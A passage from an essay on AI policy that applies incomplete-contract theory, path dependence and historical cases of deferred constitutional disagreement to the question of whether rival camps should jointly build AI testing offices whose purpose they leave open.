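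The model also suggests which instruments rivals can share most safely. Even a selfish government uses all its legal capacity to protect both groups' property, because secure property makes everyone more productive and leaves more to tax. One or both groups may therefore invest in courts even when neither will pay for tax collectors. A reliable way to measure what AI systems can do may be more like a court, since regulators, the military and companies selling products can all use it, while a power to stop training runs is more like tax collection. The comparison with courts holds only while whoever controls the measurements benefits from treating everyone alike, and an accelerationist with disappointing test results may prefer an unreliable method.

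The evidence for the theory is limited. Besley and Persson found that countries that had spent more of the years between 1816 and 1975 in foreign wars tended to have more extensive income taxes and more private lending. They made no claim about causes, and strong states may simply fight more wars. Some of the correlations also weaken among countries in the same region. Their model predicts that political stability matters most where minorities have little protection. This prediction is the closest to the control model, but they knew of no systematic evidence on it.

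### What the founding law leaves open

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain why control matters so much when an agreement is incomplete. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies of a book. The book sells unexpectedly well, and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't mention. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to do it. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, the right to decide whatever the contract hasn't assigned to someone else.

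The law that founds a testing office is a similar contract. It can specify a budget, a list of tests and a deadline for reports, but nobody can list in advance the right response to every ability a future model might have. Whoever controls the office decides the cases the law doesn't cover, and these include most of what the camps disagree about. Founders who leave an instrument's purpose open are in effect letting whoever controls it choose that purpose.

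Promises of restraint help only to a limited extent. A security hawk might assure his partners that he would override the office's scientists only in a real emergency. Grossman and Hart argue that an owner can't commit to intervening selectively, because residual rights are the ones that nobody could specify beforehand. Legal limits can lower *H* by taking some decisions away from the holder, but only in situations their drafters foresaw.

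Losing control is probably worse in politics than in Grossman and Hart's model, where the parties can renegotiate at no cost once the situation is clear. There, the extra copies get printed if they are worth printing, and owning the press only gets the printer a better price. In politics, a halt advocate can't count on negotiating a pause with an accelerationist administration, because she may have nothing it wants and no court would enforce its promise.

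Grossman and Hart worry mainly that people who expect to lose control will put less into the relationship before any dispute arises. The same could happen to a testing office. A company that distrusts the next director may share as little data as the law allows, and experts who dislike the likely holder may turn down jobs. The office would then be less useful to every camp, so *B* would fall too.

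In the control model, control is also all or nothing, and it is decided once. Hart notes in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that splitting residual rights between several owners is sometimes more efficient. Camps that share control of an office could block each other's worst uses of it, but they might also block a response they urgently need. Camps that take turns in power may restrain themselves because each wants the same treatment when it is out of office. But a camp that expects superintelligence during its own term has much less reason to worry about how its successors will treat it.

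### Options in the wrong hands

A closely related objection comes from the ethical debate about human extinction. Some people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good argue for preventing extinction anyway, because later generations will know more and could still decide, for example, not to settle other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think that keeping this option open adds only moderate value. Later generations would use it well only if they had good values, good judgement and the ability to coordinate, and a future run by such people would probably go fairly well anyway. Most of the expected harm lies in futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option.

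They illustrate this with made-up values for settling space. They assume that good and indifferent agents are equally likely to be in charge, and that the right moral view is equally likely to be mainly about preventing bad things or to give weight to creating good things as well.

| Right moral view | Indifferent agents in charge | Good agents in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly prevent bad things | −100 | −10 |
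| Also create good things | −5 | +100 |

In the −10 case, good agents would see that settlement would be a mistake and stay at home, which turns −10 into 0. If all four cases are equally likely, this option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25. Staying at home in every bad case would raise it to 25. Most of the potential value is lost because indifferent agents go ahead in the −100 case.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about dystopias, whose inhabitants are unlikely to be willing and able to reflect and change course. One reply points out that having more options includes having more ways to go disastrously wrong. In another, a commenter writes that the argument works best when the person making it will also make the choice, and that humanity might often choose the opposite of what the commenter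 would. The commenter gives the example of an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and writes that it would be little comfort if the AI first reflected at length on whether to make them green or blue.

A third reply is that the post's title claims too much, because the post only covers option value as a reason to prevent extinction. That is fair, and the option-value argument is much easier to make for a testing office. The people in charge of the office change every few years, so a bad leader may be gone before the decisive moment, and most rivals in AI policy are neither malicious nor indifferent to catastrophe.

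Part of the objection still applies, because a camp may be least likely to have control when it most needs it. In the earlier calculation, capacity was beneficial only if AI proved dangerous, which had a 30% chance. A safety advocate with an *H* of 6 whose camp has an even chance of control gains 4 if that chance is the same whether or not AI is dangerous. But AI may be more likely to become dangerous under a government that dismisses the risk. If her camp's chance of control is only 20% when AI is dangerous, she loses 1.4, even if its overall chance is still 50%. A frightening accident might instead lead voters to elect people who share her concerns, which would make her camp more likely to have control when AI is dangerous.

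Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that option value is larger for people whose main doubt is about their own moral views. The control model omits this because each camp's ends are fixed in it. A senator who isn't sure what she will want in five years may be glad to leave the decision to someone who has seen more evidence. Deferral offers much less to a halt advocate who knows what she wants and doubts that the next holder will care about it.

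### Rivals who would build it anyway

The formula assumes that a rival will have the instrument only if the camp helps to build it now. If a rival who takes power would build one anyway with probability *r*, then refusing to help prevents only part of the harm, and the expected gain from building becomes

*pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*H* − *c*

With *H* at 18 and *r* at 0.5, the chance of control needed to make building worthwhile falls from 0.56 to 0.41. If the rival is certain to build, the threshold falls to 0.11.

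This is one of the better replies to the worry about rivals, and the June 2026 executive order on classified tests of models' hacking abilities gives it some support, because it shows that a president can create some capacity without waiting for a coalition. But if a rival could build an instrument quickly after taking power, so could the camp, which would then gain less by building it early. The camp therefore has little to lose whether it helps build such an instrument or refuses.

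The reply is weaker for instruments that take years to build, such as the monitoring needed for an off switch. A rival who had to build one might lose power before it worked, but could use an inherited one immediately. Advocates of building early most want to start on these slow instruments now, so for these a camp has to estimate who is likely to be in control and how much harm they would do.

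## How do institutions acquire purposes their founders did not agree on?

The people who run a testing office hire staff, sign contracts, seek allies and write procedures for years before anyone faces the decision its founders disagreed about. Those choices can give the office a purpose that none of the founders voted for. The control model leaves this out because it treats an instrument as a finished object that one holder passes to the next. Since the 1940s, sociologists and political scientists have studied how institutions acquire purposes in this way, mostly in bodies that deal with farming, pensions and labour law, and much of what they found applies to AI.

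### Staff and local allies

The classic case is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. Philip Selznick studied it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Private power companies were fighting the new agency, so its directors sought allies. They adopted a "grass roots" policy of working through the valley's existing institutions, and handed much of the farm programme to the advisory services of the state agricultural colleges. Those services had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers.

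Selznick called this *co-optation*. An organisation under threat brings outsiders into its decisions to win their support, and the outsiders bring their own aims with them. The TVA gained defenders for its electricity programme. In exchange, and without Congress changing the law, the colleges' allies steered farm policy towards people already doing well, did little for tenants and black farmers, and opposed other New Deal agencies trying to help the rural poor.

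Selznick's explanation has competitors. *Power Plays*, a later history that re-examines his account, traces the TVA from its origins in a First World War munitions plant to its position as the largest electric utility in the United States. It puts more weight on open conflict, policy networks and "ruthless domination" than on gradual accommodation with local allies. If that is right, founders should watch conflicts at the top of a new agency as closely as its local partnerships.

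A new testing office also depends on developers for access to unreleased models, on intelligence agencies for information about threats, and on a small pool of researchers who could earn far more elsewhere. Suppose its director lets the intelligence agencies choose which hacking tests to run, in return for secure computers and protection from budget cuts. Some years later, most of the staff hold security clearances and the most important results are secret. The security hawk then has the office he wanted without winning an argument or a vote. If the director had relied on university safety researchers instead, the office might have come to serve the safety advocate's goals.

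### Programmes that create their own defenders

People outside an agency also organise around what it does. In 1935, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews research on how this works. A programme gives some people money, access or a market. They organise to keep it, and politicians who want to end the programme then face opposition that didn't exist when it began. American Civil War veterans, for example, organised after Congress first made their pensions more generous, and then demanded further increases.

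Small differences in a policy's design can decide who organises. In the 1930s, Sweden supported farm prices without limiting production, which appealed to small farmers and helped cement their alliance with industrial workers. American farm policy instead mobilised richer farmers, who often worked with conservatives in Congress against urban liberals' programmes. The policy made the Farm Bureau very influential, and the Bureau also shaped the TVA, a government agency. The Bureau had itself grown with so much official help that the economist Mancur Olson described it as a creation of the government.

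A testing office could create several such groups. Private laboratories would want its contracts, companies would employ people to handle its requests, and developers might advertise that their models had passed its tests. All of them would want testing to continue, but few would need to care whether a bad result stopped a release. A laboratory that sells tests, for example, would still be paid if officials ignored its findings. The halt advocate who helped found the office might find that its strongest defenders have no interest in a halt.

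Programmes can also create enemies. Pierson cites the American regulations of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once. Executives became more aware of their common interests and founded or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable to represent business as a whole. Testing rules that covered every developer might have the same effect on AI companies that now disagree about regulation.

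Policies also influence which skills a government has when the next problem arrives. Sweden already ran public works programmes when the Depression hit, so it was well placed to create jobs through public spending. Britain had experience with unemployment insurance, so expanding benefits was easier than organising public works. An office that has spent five years testing whether models help people make chemical weapons would probably respond to an unfamiliar danger by proposing another test, even if the danger called for a liability law or a limit on training.

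Pierson says examples of these effects are easy to find and often persuasive, but researchers don't know how common the effects are or when to expect them. He suspects that they matter most where interest groups are not yet well established. AI policy fits that description better than farming does, so if he is right, the people who design the first AI programmes will have more influence over who lobbies later.

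### Why early choices stick

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the example of an urn to show how minor early events can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this until the urn is full.

The first draw moves the share of the chosen colour from a half to two thirds. By the thousandth draw, the urn holds 1,001 balls, and one more changes the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shares therefore settle, but nobody can predict where at the start, because every final share of red is equally likely. If the first three draws are all red, the urn holds four red balls and one black, and red will end up in the majority 15 times out of 16. If a coin toss decided each new ball's colour instead, three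 early reds would make no difference in the long run, because the shares would return to half and half.

This is *path dependence* in Pierson's narrow sense, in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely. Economists call the cause *increasing returns*. The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that produce it in technology, and Pierson argues that they are common in politics too. A testing office could meet all four:

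- Setting up is expensive. Once the government has paid for secure computers and cleared staff, using them for more of the same work costs little.
- People learn by doing. Evaluators who have run a hundred biosecurity tests are good at biosecurity tests.
- The work is more useful when others fit in with it. Developers arrange their internal checks around the office's methods, and testing institutes abroad adopt them so that they can compare results.
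- People bet on the likely winner. If companies expect one set of tests to become the standard, they support it, which makes it the standard.

An office might begin by studying chemical weapons because its first director happened to know about them. A decade later, someone who wanted it to study discrimination would be asking it to abandon skills, equipment and agreements developed for another subject. In the first month, she might have needed only one conversation to change its focus.

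The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that bad arrangements last, because investors can see when a better technology is available and profit from switching to it. Pierson replies that politics has no equivalent of these far-sighted investors. Voters and officials find it hard to tell which policies work, badly performing agencies rarely face competitors, and politicians face the drawbacks of a change while their successors enjoy the benefits. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on a pension shortfall that would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The rules of government also make change difficult, often on purpose, because the people who write them expect their rivals to take power.

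But governments can sometimes change course faster than markets, because they can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to metric units, which he considers a modest case because the cost of switching was low and the main difficulty was getting people to do it together. Changing a testing standard might be similar. Other scholars have used the term "path dependence" much more loosely, and Page (2006) complains in *Path Dependence* that it has come to cover almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns.

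The urn model also leaves out a director, which matters a great deal for AI. In a real office, someone may have the authority to do the equivalent of adding a thousand black balls at once.

### Old rules with new uses

Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) observe in *Drift and conversion* that scholars generally treated institutions as fixed until fairly recently. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, explain how institutions can change a great deal without a revolution or even a new law. They note that some institutions are "ambiguous compromises" between people who agree on means but differ on goals. This fairly describes deferral. They argue that such compromises are always open to change, because the people who benefit from them have to keep defending their interpretation of the rules.

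They distinguish four kinds of change. For a testing office, these would look as follows:

- *Displacement* replaces the old rules with new ones. Congress might abolish the office and create a licensing agency.
- *Layering* adds new rules to the old ones. Congress might tell the office to promote American AI exports as well as test models, and the second job might gradually take up most of its time.
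- *Drift* occurs when the rules stay the same while the world changes and nobody updates them. A duty to report expensive training runs would cover less and less if developers learned to build dangerous models cheaply.
- *Conversion* means using the same rules for a new purpose. A director might use the office's testing powers mainly to certify models for sale, or to study the weaknesses of foreign ones.

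The kind of change to expect depends on how much freedom the rules give the people who apply them and on whether opponents can block a change.

| | Rules leave little discretion | Rules leave much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can block changes | Layering | Drift |
| Opponents can't block changes | Displacement | Conversion |

A testing office with a short founding law and a director whom the administration can replace belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. Founders who disagree about ends are likely to write this kind of law, because every detail they add gives them more to argue about. An office with a fixed list of tests and a board drawn from several camps would be nearer the top left, though its rivals could still add new duties to it.

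Mahoney and Thelen give several reasons why rules leave so much room for interpretation. Like the contracts that Grossman and Hart studied, rules can't cover every situation in advance. They also rely on unstated understandings, which may fade. Finally, the people who enforce a rule are often not the people who designed it.

Of their examples, France's Auroux laws of the early 1980s are the most worrying for coalition builders. A Socialist government wanted to strengthen trade unions by giving workers more of a voice in each workplace. A minority in its coalition cared more about workers managing their own firms, and the resulting package mixed the two ideas. Employers, who had never been part of the coalition, used the ambiguities to set up forms of representation within individual firms. These competed with the unions, and the laws ended up weakening them.

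The American Equal Employment Opportunity Commission changed in the other direction. The compromise that created it in 1964 made it very weak, more or less deliberately. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This example should worry an accelerationist who accepts a testing office because it has no power to stop a release. Test results could become evidence in lawsuits, and courts could find a developer negligent for ignoring a bad result.

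### When vague goals meet real decisions

The ambiguity that lets each camp support a law for its own reasons also gives the people who implement it room to interpret it, as Zahariadis and Exadaktylos point out in *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (2016).

Richard Matland's *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) argues that we can predict who will interpret a policy from how ambiguous it is and how much conflict surrounds it. The paper addressed a split between researchers who studied implementation from the top down, starting with what lawmakers ordered, and those who studied it from the bottom up, starting with what local staff did. The AI examples in this version of his table are illustrative.

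| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals and means | Administrative implementation: resources decide the outcome. Example: a standard format for reporting test scores | Political implementation: power decides. Example: a three-year override of state AI laws |
| Vague goals or means | Experimental implementation: local conditions and the people who take part decide. Example: a voluntary programme to record AI flaws | Symbolic implementation: the strength of local coalitions decides. Example: a testing office whose results could delay a release |

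A "symbolic" law is still carried out, but it settles so little that different groups can do this in quite different ways. For a testing office, the "local" coalition would be the people closest to the work, such as the evaluators, the agency that lends them computers and the staff who handle government requests at each developer. A senator who voted for the office may have less influence over a particular test than a manager who decides how many days the evaluators get with the model.

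Wording can move an instrument from one cell to another. A ban on exporting named chips is clear, so people fight over whether to adopt it. If officials may license exports they judge to be in the national interest, much of the fight moves to the licensing office.

An instrument can also move from one cell to another while its wording stays the same. As long as a testing office has never delayed anything, the camps have little to fight about, and the office fits the experimental cell. When its results first cause a serious delay, the conflict returns and the office moves into the symbolic cell, with its goals still vague. The founders may therefore see years of smooth cooperation as proof that leaving the purpose unsettled works, although nobody has yet tested that approach.

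Matland's categories are useful for asking who will decide, but they don't predict which coalition will be strongest, and people can disagree about which category an instrument belongs in. For the control model, the main lesson is that the holder may be a group rather than the person formally in charge.

### Hardening and redirection

Critics of deferral often argue both that institutions become harder to abolish or strip of their powers over time, and that later holders can easily redirect them to new purposes. Path dependence supports the first claim, and conversion supports the second. The two claims seem to conflict, because a rival cannot take over an office that nobody can change.

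An office can be hard to abolish and still be redirected to a new purpose, because most of what makes it hard to abolish has little to do with its purpose. Trained evaluators, secure computers and a legal right to examine unreleased models are as useful to a security hawk as to a safety advocate. Contractors want the work to continue, whoever reads the results. Being hard to abolish can even make an office more likely to be redirected, because a newcomer who would struggle to abolish it or build a substitute has a strong reason to take it over.

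American pensions show how a rule can last while its political purpose changes. Mahoney and Thelen describe how Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to finance Social Security through their own contributions, partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Long after the populist threat had faded, the same rule protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. Pierson explains that the programme also lasted partly because current workers pay for current pensioners. Switching to private savings would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own, whatever people thought pensions were for.

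Workplace safety regulation is a closer parallel to a testing office. Mahoney and Thelen note that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has produced very different results under different presidents, depending on how vigorously it enforced the same laws. Each administration inherited the agency and its powers and chose how to use them.

Some things tie an institution to its original purpose. Employees who joined because they believed in the mission may resist a new one, at least until they leave, and founders can write rules that limit whoever controls the institution later. A group that depends on a particular result will also defend that result, not just the institution's budget. If hospitals came to rely on an office's warnings about medical AI, they would object if it stopped publishing them.

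The control model can show why a lasting but easily redirected instrument is the worst case. Let *s* be the chance that someone closes the instrument before it matters, and *d* the chance that a rival in control manages to turn it against the camp. The camp's expected net gain is then

(1 − *s*)[*pB* − (1 − *p*)*dH*] − *c*

This assumes that closure is equally likely whoever is in charge, and that a rival who fails to redirect the instrument neither helps nor harms the camp. For example, in the case of the accelerationist's fear of an off switch, suppose *H* is 60, *B* is 18, *c* is 2 and the chance of control is 50%.

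| | Hard to redirect (*d* = 0.2) | Easy to redirect (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Never closed (*s* = 0) | +1 | −23 |
| Even chance of closure (*s* = 0.5) | −0.5 | −12.5 |

The accelerationist gains most from a lasting instrument if it keeps its purpose, and loses most if it is redirected. If the instrument might be closed, a rival can do less damage with it, but the camp is also more likely to have built something it will never use. If the instrument is certain to last, building it is worthwhile only if the chance of hostile redirection is below about 23%. Hardening therefore helps a coalition that has settled on a purpose and can protect it, but if the coalition has deferred that question, each year of hardening makes the instrument more valuable to whoever eventually controls it.

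### How often institutions die

Studies of organisational survival give a rough idea of *s*. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) tracked 175 American federal agencies from 1923 and found that 148 of them (85%) still existed in 1973. People who say that government agencies live forever usually have this figure in mind.

Later studies found that many more institutions had disappeared. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had disappeared by 1997. Political turnover was an important cause, since agencies were more likely to be terminated when their opponents came to power. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer existed.

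The two American studies differ partly because they looked at different agencies. Kaufman began with agencies that already existed in 1923 and had therefore survived their early years, whereas Lewis followed new ones from their creation. A testing office founded in the 2020s has more in common with Lewis's agencies, so its founders shouldn't assume it will still exist when they need it.

Private organisations show a similar mixture. Pierson reports that Theda Skocpol counted 58 American voluntary associations that had enrolled more than 1% of the population at some point since the 1830s, or half that share if they admitted only one sex. At the time of her study, 26 were still above that threshold. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above it for at least five decades and ten were still above it. That is impressive for associations that people can leave whenever they like, but most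 of the 40 had fallen below the threshold.

These numbers show that institutions are not always permanent. Mahoney and Thelen go further and cite research suggesting that true lock-in is rare. But survival counts are a poor measure of whether an institution has kept its purpose. An agency that abandons its founders' goals may count as a survivor because it keeps its staff and powers. If Congress merges an agency into a larger department, it may count as dead even though the same people carry on the same work. The American testing office has changed its name since its founding, so a researcher would have to decide whether to count it as one office or several.

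A high rate of agency closures is also not entirely good news for people who worry about rivals. The camp that built an agency loses its investment if opponents tend to close it when they take power, and may lose more if they prefer to redirect it.

### Path dependence in new AI institutions

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) applies some of these ideas to AI, arguing that the first institutions will matter especially because governments will see AI through them. Nobody knows which kinds of governance AI will eventually need, but the institutions governments build now will be hard to change and will constrain or speed up later efforts. Deciding not to build an institution also has lasting effects.

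Stix thinks that founders should decide early what an institution is for. But by "purpose" she mainly means its role. She describes four:

- a coordinator, which brings together the work of several governments or agencies
- an analyser, which collects information and draws conclusions from it
- a developer, which proposes policies
- an investigator, which checks whether companies or governments follow the rules

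The halt advocate and the accelerationist could agree that a testing office should be an analyser and still disagree completely about what its analysis should lead to. Choosing the office's role therefore doesn't settle its purpose, although it limits how much anyone who later controls the office can do. An investigator with a legal right to inspect a company's records is more worth controlling than an analyser that works from public data.

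Even the modest roles carry some power. The countries that set up a coordinator choose its first priorities, which may give them a lasting advantage. An analyser depends on whoever supplies its information, and whoever commissions a study can influence the answer by how they word the question. If the accelerationist asks a testing office how much a model would raise productivity and the halt advocate asks whether anyone could shut it down, both may get honest answers that support what they already wanted. Stix recommends giving institutions their own technical staff and equipment, because officials who can't check a claim about AI have to rely on the people making it.

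She also suggests that a body that develops policy could have a mandate that outlasts election cycles, but her own example shows how hard that is. Several governments created commissioners to speak for future generations. They added these commissioners to structures not designed for long-term thinking, and most of the efforts soon failed, before they could become established.

Stix puts more emphasis on hardening than the survival figures justify, and says less about what happens when someone new takes over an institution and keeps it but changes its aims. But she also observes that when something unexpected happens, governments often turn to the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than creating new ones. This applies to both hardening and changes of aim. In a sudden AI emergency, a government would probably give the response to its existing testing office,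 with whatever staff, methods and allies the office had acquired by then.

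## What happened when founders put off disagreements about purpose?

Constitution writers often face a harder version of the testing office's problem, because they must set up a government for people who disagree about what their country is for. *Constitution-writing in deeply divided societies* (Lerner, 2010) describes how the founders of India, Ireland and Israel made firm decisions about how parliament and government would work. On questions such as the place of religion, they postponed the decision, used vague language or wrote contradictory clauses into the constitution.

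The four cases below are Israel, India, an unenforceable declaration, and an American agency that licensed nuclear reactors.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

In December 1948, the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The governments that voted for it agreed on a list of rights, including fair trials, free expression and education, but left open why people have these rights.

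The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told the best-known story about putting off disagreements over purpose. At a UNESCO meeting, someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

Maritain's story is often told about the Declaration, but the Declaration was drafted by the UN Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, not by UNESCO. UNESCO had sent a survey on the philosophy of human rights to at least 150 people and institutions, and about 60 replied. Most of the Commission's members apparently didn't know about the survey, according to The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), and the Commission voted 8 to 4 against using UNESCO's report or sending it to member states.

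The replies were also less harmonious than the story suggests. The critic Herbert Read thought it futile to discuss human rights before finding a cure for sadism. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined to take part because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* collects these documents and argues that the survey can't show that human rights are universal. Still, the Declaration's drafters did avoid saying what human rights are based on. They deleted a phrase saying that people have reason and conscience "by nature", and Brazil withdrew a proposal to mention God.

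The Declaration had no real holder. It wasn't a treaty, and the Commission had decided in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints. Governments could therefore vote for the Declaration with little risk that a rival would use it to force them to change their laws. In the control model, *H* was close to zero.

The disagreements returned when governments tried to write binding treaties. They finished in 1966 with two treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, partly because the two sides in the Cold War cared about different rights. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second. Campaigners around the world still cite the Declaration, but governments that want to ignore it usually can.

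### Israel's postponed constitution

In June 1950, Israel's parliament, the Knesset, voted 50 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to build a constitution gradually out of separate "Basic Laws". This decision, known as the Harari resolution, postponed the question of whether the law of a Jewish state should follow religious tradition.

Religious parties warned that a secular constitution could start a "war of cultures". They had only 16 of the 120 seats, but the government took their warning seriously. The country had just fought a war with its neighbours, and in 1948 its army had sunk a ship carrying weapons for a rival Jewish militia. Non-Jewish minorities took no part in the debate.

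Meanwhile, religious authorities ran much of family life under an arrangement called the religious status quo. Religious courts had exclusive control of marriage and divorce, and Orthodox rabbis controlled conversion to Judaism. Some of the arrangement rested on ordinary laws and some only on custom.

Israel still has no complete constitution. Between 2003 and 2006, a Knesset committee tried to draft one "by wide consent" but ended up listing the disagreements. The interim arrangement has become very hard to change. Lerner reports that hundreds of thousands of Israelis can't legally marry in their own country. Many are immigrants from the former Soviet Union whom the rabbis don't recognise as Jews and who belong to no other religion. Husbands can also refuse their wives a divorce, and some use this power to avoid paying alimony.

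Israel's founders thought they were moving the dispute from rigid constitutional law to flexible everyday politics. Lerner argues that the result was in many ways more rigid than a written constitution, which at least has an amendment procedure. But deferral may not be the only cause. Religious parties have often held the balance of power in Israeli coalitions, so they might have won similar concessions under a written constitution. And if the secular leaders were right about the danger of violence, the delay also helped prevent it.

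### India's civil code

Article 44 of India's constitution directs the state to "endeavour to secure" a uniform civil code, meaning one law of marriage, divorce and inheritance for people of every religion. The founders agreed on this aspiration but put it in a section that no court can enforce. They left the decision to later parliaments, partly to reassure Muslims who had stayed in India after the violence of partition in 1947.

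Parliament could therefore act whenever it liked, and until it did, each community kept its own family law. In 1955 and 1956, Parliament reformed Hindu law but left Muslim law alone. After that, a uniform code would mainly change Muslim law, so Muslims could more easily see it as imposed by the majority.

This became a national crisis in 1985, when the Supreme Court ruled that Shah Bano, a divorced Muslim woman, had a right to maintenance from her former husband. The judges also called for a uniform code. Muslim religious authorities saw the ruling as an attempt to absorb their community, and the government gave way, passing a law in 1986 that excluded divorced Muslim women from the provision the court had relied on. When a petitioner later asked the Supreme Court to make the government introduce a uniform code, it said this was a matter for the legislature.

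By then, the code was gaining different backers. Its early champions included secular modernisers such as Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, but Hindu nationalists later made it one of their main causes. In January 2025, Uttarakhand, a state run by the Hindu nationalist BJP, became the first since independence to bring its own common civil code into force. The code bans polygamy and requires unmarried couples who live together to register with the state. A secular feminist who supported Article 44 in 1949 might welcome the polygamy ban but hate the registration rule, and by supporting the article she had left both decisions to whoever won later elections.

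The same constitution postponed two other disputes with better results. It let Parliament redraw state boundaries by a simple majority, and within a decade Parliament had reorganised the states by language. The constitution also kept English in official use alongside Hindi for an interim 15 years. After violent riots in non-Hindi-speaking states in the 1960s, Parliament gave up on a single national language and kept English. Lerner notes that Sri Lanka, by contrast, stopped using English for government posts, a decision many people think contributed to its civil war.

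### The US Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the closest of the four cases to an AI testing office. Congress created it in 1946 to put nuclear weapons and research under civilian control. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC the added jobs of encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. The law required reactors to be safe but didn't define how safe, so Congress put off deciding how much to slow the industry for the sake of safety.

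Five commissioners answered that question in practice, one licence at a time. A joint committee of Congress that strongly favoured nuclear power oversaw them. The record suggests that promotion usually came first:

- In 1956, the AEC's own safety advisers said there wasn't enough evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe at that site. The AEC let construction begin anyway and declined to publish their report. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt.
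- In the mid-1960s, the AEC updated a study of how much damage a severe accident could do. The new estimates were worse than the old ones, and the AEC didn't release them until 1973.
- The division that developed new reactors also controlled the money for safety research. It favoured work on a future type of reactor over the regulators' questions about emergency cooling in existing ones.
- In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's approach to a new environmental law made a mockery of it.

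The Atomic Energy Commission's regulators did win some arguments. The commission separated them from its promotional staff in 1961, and by the early 1970s power companies were complaining about new safety requirements and slow licensing. But the regulators and the promotional staff still answered to the same five commissioners.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate energy agency took over reactor development and weapons. The split was also an agreement among people with different aims. Critics of nuclear power wanted a tougher regulator, while the Nixon administration, which had proposed the split during an energy crisis, hoped for faster licensing.

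After the split, the NRC no longer had to promote the industry, and it had its own research office. But it kept most of the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Later critics complained that the NRC was so cautious that it kept clean power plants from being built. In 2024, fifty years after the split, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, which meant the NRC again had to weigh the two aims against each other.

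### When does delay help, and whom?

Ginsburg and Dixon's *Deciding not to decide* (2011) gives two reasons for constitution writers to leave an issue to later legislators. One is that reaching a decision can be difficult enough to wreck the whole negotiation. The other is that the writers may make the wrong decision, which later legislators may avoid because they know more.

Such deferral is common. In one study of 981 national constitutions, 59% explicitly left at least one of 120 issues to ordinary law. After allowing for several other differences between countries, each additional deferral clause was associated with a roughly 5% lower risk that the country would replace its constitution. This is some evidence that deferral helps constitutions last, though countries that defer more may differ in ways the data don't capture. A constitution, like an agency, can also last without doing what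 its founders wanted.

Putting off a disagreement does little good if the later legislature can't settle it either. By one count, Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws to complete it. The country's Congress was so fragmented that it left many of these issues undecided, and the president, the courts and the states settled others. Iraq's founders, working to an American deadline, left much of the sharing of oil revenue to a new parliament. Several years later, parliament had still not passed a national oil law, and the Kurdish region had claimed the right to make its own. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, find that courts in several countries, including Germany and Colombia, have successfully put off decisions, but also warn that delay sometimes just postpones an inevitable conflict.

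Even when delay leads to a decision, it may favour the side whose position is getting stronger. Ireland's 1922 constitution declared that all power came from the Irish people but also made the British king head of state, because each side insisted on its own clauses. The Irish leader Michael Collins saw the document as a stepping stone to full independence. He was right, because British power declined and the royal symbols were gone within 15 years.

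People can also misjudge which side will gain power later. At the convention that wrote the US constitution, southern delegates accepted that Congress could regulate trade between the states by a simple majority. In return, Congress couldn't interfere with the slave trade for 20 years. Some historians think the southerners expected migration to the southwest to give the South control of Congress by the time the 20 years were up, but people moved northwest instead. Camps in the control model can be overoptimistic in the same way.

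Putting off a disagreement favors one group most when the interim arrangement already gives that group what it wants and the group can block changes. Religious parties in Israel were in this position, as were Muslim religious authorities in India after 1986. Both could keep what they had without winning the argument about the state's purpose, as long as it remained unsettled.

Founders can reduce this problem by choosing an interim rule that both sides can tolerate. Australia's constitution set temporary rules for federal elections, which applied until parliament passed its own. Parliament took one year to replace some and 17 to replace others, and Ginsburg and Dixon think the delay made no practical difference. Such a rule is harder to find for AI, because development continues by default, and the halt advocate can't accept that for long.

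### Do these agreements need binding precedent?

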